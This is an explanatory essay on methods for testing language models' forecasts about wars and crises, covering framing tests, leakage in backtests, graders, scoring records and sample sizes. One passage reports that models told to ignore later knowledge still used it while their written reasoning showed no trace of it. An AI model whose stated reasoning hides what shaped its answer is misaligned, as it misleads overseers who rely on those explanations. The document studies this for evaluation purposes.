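A framing test changes the wording of a question but not the facts in it. The tester asks how likely the regime is to survive and how likely it is to fall, then asks again as a supporter of the war, as an opponent, and in Persian, Hebrew and English. Once the tester converts every answer into a chance of survival, the figures should match.

Models give slightly different answers each time, so comparing one answer to each wording proves little. Suppose repeated answers have a standard deviation of 5 points. Two single answers will then differ by 13 points or more by chance about one time in fifteen. If the tester averages ten answers to each wording, the two averages will differ by more than 4.4 points by chance only one time in twenty.

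A third test checks how forecasts change as news arrives. A forecaster who says 80% today should expect to say 80% next month, on average. If they expected the figure to fall, they should already have lowered it. The forecast may well change, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the starting figure.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies this rule to models' forecasts. If high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the model is giving its first view too much weight, while the opposite pattern means it is overreacting to news. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that random variation can make a sensible forecaster seem to overreact. A model that usually answers 70% may happen to say 76% the first time, and its next answer will then probably be lower even without any news. The tester can reduce this problem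 by asking twice at the start, using one answer to sort the forecasts into high and low and the other to measure the change.

The size of the revision matters too. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares models' revisions with those of a crowd of human forecasters. Li and colleagues, who ran the study of the Iran war's first week, report that the paper found models usually revised too little and did so inconsistently. The crowd can also be wrong, so a tester should include cases where the right revision is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, an announcement of progress in talks should raise the chance of a lasting deal from 30% to about 34%, while an end to the blockade should raise it to about 84%. A model that raises its forecast by 20 points after the announcement is giving the headline too much weight.

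### Grading answers for substance

The checks for empty hedging in an earlier section work on one sentence at a time. To apply them to thousands of answers, a developer can give a grading model a rubric:

- How many claims could someone mark right or wrong on a stated date?
- Does each of those claims have a probability, in figures or in words?
- Does each condition indicate which way it would move the forecast?
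- How far does the answer move a reader's estimates away from the base rates?

The last item needs a separate reader, as in the training method described earlier. A large move shows that the answer had content, though not that it was right.

The grader may reward length or an expert tone, so the developer should test it first. For example, the developer can take a good answer and replace its forecasts with phrases like "remains to be seen", keeping the length the same. If the grade barely drops, the rubric isn't distinguishing answers that make forecasts from answers that don't.

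OpenAI checked its rubrics in a similar way for Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that measures how well models follow the company's rulebook. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that people labeled sample responses as compliant or not, and the researchers checked whether each rubric led to the same verdict. The tests use 596 prompts on 225 specific rules. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, though GPT-5 Thinking may have benefited from grading itself.

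Guo and Wolfe don't mention forecasts. Their prompts cover every policy section that concerns text, which would include the one on expressing uncertainty, but there are only 596 prompts, fewer than three per rule. The grader checks whether a response follows the rules, not whether its predictions come true, so a model could assign a 70% probability to claims that come true half the time and still get full marks. The tests date from March 2026, before October's reorganization of the Model Spec.

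### Testing on past events

To measure accuracy without waiting, researchers often ask a model to predict events that have already happened. The main flaw in these tests is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model. For example, a model asked in 2026 to predict how long the Suez Canal would stay closed after June 1967 was almost certainly trained on text that gives the answer.

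*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that leakage can also come from the question itself. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be "no". In one set of test questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

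Researchers who write questions from old news stories create a related problem, because they can ask things nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024.

Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous later because of COVID-19. Some pages also change without getting a new date. Even accurate dates don't always prevent leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) hid everything published from the day a question resolved onward, but a report of a Monaco race had already appeared on the last permitted day.

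Published knowledge cutoffs are only approximate. GPT-4o normally claimed no knowledge of events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October, but leaving a few months between the cutoff and the first test question is still a sensible precaution.

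A faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without the memory, a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If the memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derived this result and planted leaks to test it. They trained two copies of a model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same except that only the first copy's documents gave the outcomes. With 64 documents per question, the first copy's Brier score was 0.063 lower. The advantage was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest. Leakage therefore helps most with events that surprised people and received heavy coverage, such as the closure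 of the Strait of Hormuz.

The usual test for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie proved that this comparison can't establish whether leakage occurred. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still did better on the older questions, probably because a model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones.

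Similar scores before and after a model's training cutoff don't rule out leakage. Li and colleagues studied Polymarket questions and found that each Claude model's average Brier scores before and after its cutoff were within 0.03 of each other. But prominent events were relatively easy for the models before the cutoff and relatively hard after it, a difference that didn't show up in the averages.

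To estimate leakage properly, researchers need a comparison, such as a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes. They can also look for a sudden change in scores at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found such a change of about 0.08 in GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage in several other models, though their method could have missed small leaks.

A quicker check is to test whether the model can recall the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model only a company's name and a date and asks which way the outcome went. A confident answer suggests recall, because the model has no other information. A historian could ask, "What happened at the Suez Canal on 5 June 1975?" and drop the forecasting question if the model answers that the canal reopened.

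### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a researcher can simply tell a model, "Use only what you knew before January 2023." The study used nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus. Some questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and the others after every model's cutoff.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have read. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage overall, but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, perhaps because wars and elections get so much coverage.

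Asking the models to reason step by step didn't prevent leakage. More than 98% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after January 2023, yet their forecasts still benefited from training data about later events. The models trained most heavily to reason kept the largest advantage. A researcher therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's explanation.

The later questions might have been harder. To test this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, which only one of them could have read about. That model scored 0.136 and the other scored 0.204, although they did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. Zhang and Stadie's point applies too, because the first model also knew more about the months leading up to the events. Part of the gap may therefore reflect legitimate knowledge, but the method is too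 unreliable for judging an assistant's foresight about wars.

### Models that have never read the answer

The surest way to keep an outcome from a model is to train it only on text written before it. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English texts from 1700 to 1913. The model assigned lower probabilities to short descriptions of historical events when the events happened after 1913, as it should.

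Even so, the model's training data included a little information from after the cutoff, such as the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to journals and other series that libraries had dated by their first volume.

TypewriterLM is also weak. The better of its two chat versions gave the year and correct details for only 6.2% of the earlier events it was asked about. If it made a bad forecast about the twentieth century, that might be because it had learned too little about the nineteenth.

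*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on pre-1931 text. The model recalled 34.5% of earlier events in Luo and colleagues' test, but it also identified who was president in 1936. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, its makers found that events after the cutoff were increasingly hard for the model to predict, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and that the difficulty then leveled off.

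Unfamiliar words can surprise a model as much as an unexpected event, so surprise doesn't measure how well it forecasts. Talkie's makers plan to measure how its forecasts get worse at longer horizons, but the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...* reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and predict steamships and railroads in 2026.

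Models with more recent training cutoffs may be more useful. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve small models, each trained on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. A researcher could ask the 2013 model what Syria's civil war would change within ten years and mark the answer today. The published test was about stock returns, and models trained on text from the outcome period had a significant advantage. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes results from such models as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy, so a low score from one of them is weak evidence about how a leading assistant would perform.

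### Keeping a record that someone can score

The cleanest test is to save the answer and compare it with the outcome once that is known. The record should include the exact question, the full answer, the date, the model's version and the news the model found. Li and colleagues' archive from the first week of the Iran war is a small example. Because an assistant may answer differently each time, the developer should save several answers to each question.

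Someone then has to list the claims and their probabilities before the outcomes are known. In the good answer to the Iran question, the 80% chance that the regime survives is easy to record. The 70% and 85% figures are conditional forecasts, and only the one whose condition is met can be scored. For "Ships probably won't return in near-normal numbers", the person listing the claims can use the earlier threshold of 80% of 2025 traffic, but still needs a figure for "probably". A conversion table fixed in advance might set it at 70%.

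Two people should make the list separately. If one reads "The regime will face serious challenges" as a forecast of collapse and the other doesn't, the claim is too vague to score. Ignoring such claims would reward vagueness, so the developer should report how many there were. As in training, the developer should also use a fixed list of questions and score any that the assistant skips or answers vaguely as if it had given the base rate.

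The developer also has to decide in advance how each claim will be resolved. "Under a supreme leader" is ambiguous if the post is vacant on 1 March 2031 or two rival governments both claim to have filled it. Agreeing on how to resolve these cases is much easier now, when nobody knows whose forecast the decision would help. The rules should name a source, a backup source and the dates for scoring.

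Programs can do much of the work of writing forecasting questions and checking their outcomes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafted 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles, and kept 1,499 after filtering. The questions concerned the last months of 2025, and 61 were about Iran's nuclear program. In January 2026, three copies of an AI agent looked up each outcome, and a different model broke ties.

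A human expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions were impossible to resolve fairly, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, so checking the full set would take about 325 hours.

Errors in grading outcomes matter most for confident forecasts. If the system marks 5% of true claims as false and 5% of false claims as true, claims that come true 95% of the time will seem to come true about 90% of the time. A well-calibrated assistant would then look overconfident, so people should check the results that contradict its most confident forecasts.

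Verifying that an event didn't happen is often harder than verifying that it did. If the United States attacked Greenland, everyone would hear about it, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it hasn't. But this evidence means little for obscure events, such as the US Treasury adding five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list, a question Bosse and colleagues' agents got wrong. Over five years, a source may also disappear or change its definitions, so the developer should save copies of the relevant pages every few months.

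### "Not yet", "no" and hindsight

A claim that hasn't come true should be marked false only after its deadline. If Iran hasn't left the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 2029, a forecast that it will leave by 2031 is still open. "Iran will build a nuclear weapon", with no date, can turn out true but never false, so it belongs with the vague claims. A question that proves impossible to resolve should be marked void rather than "no".

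Scoring claims as soon as they come true distorts the results. Suppose an assistant gives a 20% chance to each of ten dramatic events by 2031, and two of them happen in 2028. A judge who scores only those two will report a poor Brier score of 0.64. In 2031, when the other eight resolve as "no", the average will be 0.16, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. Judges should therefore score all claims with the same deadline on the same day.

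People who know how a war ended tend to think the result was obvious. They will read the phrase "serious challenges" in an earlier answer as a warning if the regime fell and as appropriate caution if it survived. A language model used as a judge may have the same problem, because its training data may include the outcome.

Whoever lists the claims in an answer should finish before the outcome is known, and whoever looks up the outcome shouldn't see the forecasts. If someone has to interpret an old answer later, the developer can mix in altered copies that predict the opposite. A judge who finds foresight in both the original and an altered copy is relying on hindsight.

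### Ten claims scored against base rates

Suppose ten claims from archived answers about the war have all resolved by 2036. The table compares the assistant's Brier scores with those of someone who gave only the base rates. The outcomes, the forecasts and most of the base rates are invented.

| Claim | Assistant | Base rate | Outcome | Assistant's score | Base rate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
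| Heavy bombing in the first half of 2027 | 30% | 20% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| US blockade lifted for 90 days by June 2027 | 35% | 50% | No | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| A major Asian importer signs a fee agreement by the end of 2027 | 10% | 5% | No | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Work starts on several new pipelines by the end of 2027 | 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Iran exports at least as much oil in 2028 as in 2025 | 45% | 60% | Yes | 0.30 | 0.16 |
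| Ship traffic at 80% of its 2025 level in early 2029 | 40% | 70% | No | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The Islamic Republic governs in March 2031 | 80% | 85% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Iran still charges ships in March 2031 | 60% | 30% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Iran's economy smaller in 2031 than in 2025 | 60% | 50% | No | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| US Navy headquarters still in Bahrain in March 2036 | 75% | 85% | Yes | 0.06 | 0.02 |
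| **Average** | | | | **0.14** | **0.21** |

The assistant beats the base rate by 0.07, although the base rate did better on six of the ten claims. Most of the advantage comes from the two claims about ship traffic and fees, and so depends largely on whether Iran and the United States agreed on free passage in 2028. If they had, both claims could have had the opposite outcome, in which case the assistant would have scored 0.18 and the base rate 0.13.

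Calibration would be an even worse guide with so few claims. Paleka and colleagues give the example of electing a pope from 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated but much more useful. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first, since lower scores are better.

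### How many claims are enough

Suppose that an assistant gives 70% to a set of claims that really come true 60% of the time. If the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the assistant is well calibrated, the number of independent claims needed is

(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 170.

The outcomes of claims about the same war are correlated. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, n claims contain as much information as n / (1 + 0.2 × (n − 1)) independent ones. Fifty claims about Iran contain as much information as about five independent claims, and so would a thousand. The table shows how many separate crises a tester would need to reach the equivalent of 170 independent claims, if the crises don't affect one another.

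| Claims per crisis | Equivalent independent claims | Crises needed | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 170 | 170 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 48 | 480 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 37 | 1,850 |

Checking ten claims about each of 48 crises is as informative as checking 50 claims about each of 37, and takes about a quarter of the work. There aren't 48 suitable wars to wait for, so the collection has to include other kinds of event. The forecasts might then be good on average but still bad for wars.

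When the outcomes of many questions are correlated, a forecaster can also score well by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2024 who treats one result of the US presidential election as certain and bases every other forecast on it. If the race is even, this forecaster has a 50% chance of an excellent score. A developer who compares many models on a single war may therefore pick one whose extreme forecasts happened to be right. Testing the same models on several unrelated crises makes this less likely.

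### Checks before the deadline

Developers can use indicators to partly check an answer within months. In July 2027, the developer can score the forecast of heavy bombing and ask the assistant about the regime again. If the bombing didn't resume and nothing else important changed, the new figure should be about 85%, as the original answer implied. A figure of 60% would suggest that either the original conditional forecast or the new forecast is wrong.

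This check can show that the assistant's forecasts agree with one another, but not that 85% is correct.

Another early check is reciprocal scoring, which judges a forecaster by how well they predict the estimates of a skilled panel. Suppose ten forecasters with good records study the Iranian regime separately, and their median estimate is 76%. An assistant that said 80% gets a penalty of (0.80 − 0.76)² = 0.0016, while one that said 55% gets 0.044. If the assistant can't see the panel's estimates, its best strategy is usually to reason carefully about Iran, because the panel will do the same.

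The method can be used over any time horizon, but it measures agreement with the panel rather than accuracy. If the whole panel overestimates how long autocracies last, an assistant that shares the mistake will score better than one that has noticed it. Good forecasters' records also come mostly from questions that resolved within months. A large disagreement with the panel is a reason to examine the assistant's reasoning, though the panel may turn out to be wrong.

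### When the model retires first

The model that made the forecast will probably be out of use long before March 2031, so its score will come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust it. Its successors may reason quite differently.

The developer can make the result more useful by asking each new model the same open questions when it is released. By 2031 it will have forecasts about Iran's regime from successive models, with horizons from five years down to a few weeks. If it does this for dozens of crises, it can measure how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens and whether newer models do better at the same horizon. It should also record how each answer was produced, because a finding that starting from base rates improves forecasts is more likely to apply to a new model than any single model's score.

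Retired models are also worth keeping because researchers can use them to test long-term forecasts against known outcomes. In 2031, a model whose training ended in early 2026 will have no information about the five years since. With a dated copy of the news from 2026, researchers could ask it new five-year questions and score the answers the same day, without having to tell it to ignore later events. They would have to choose the questions from what people were asking in 2026, or hindsight would affect their choices. The test would measure how well a five-year-old model forecasts five years ahead. To judge whether its successor does better, researchers would have to compare the two on shorter forecasts.
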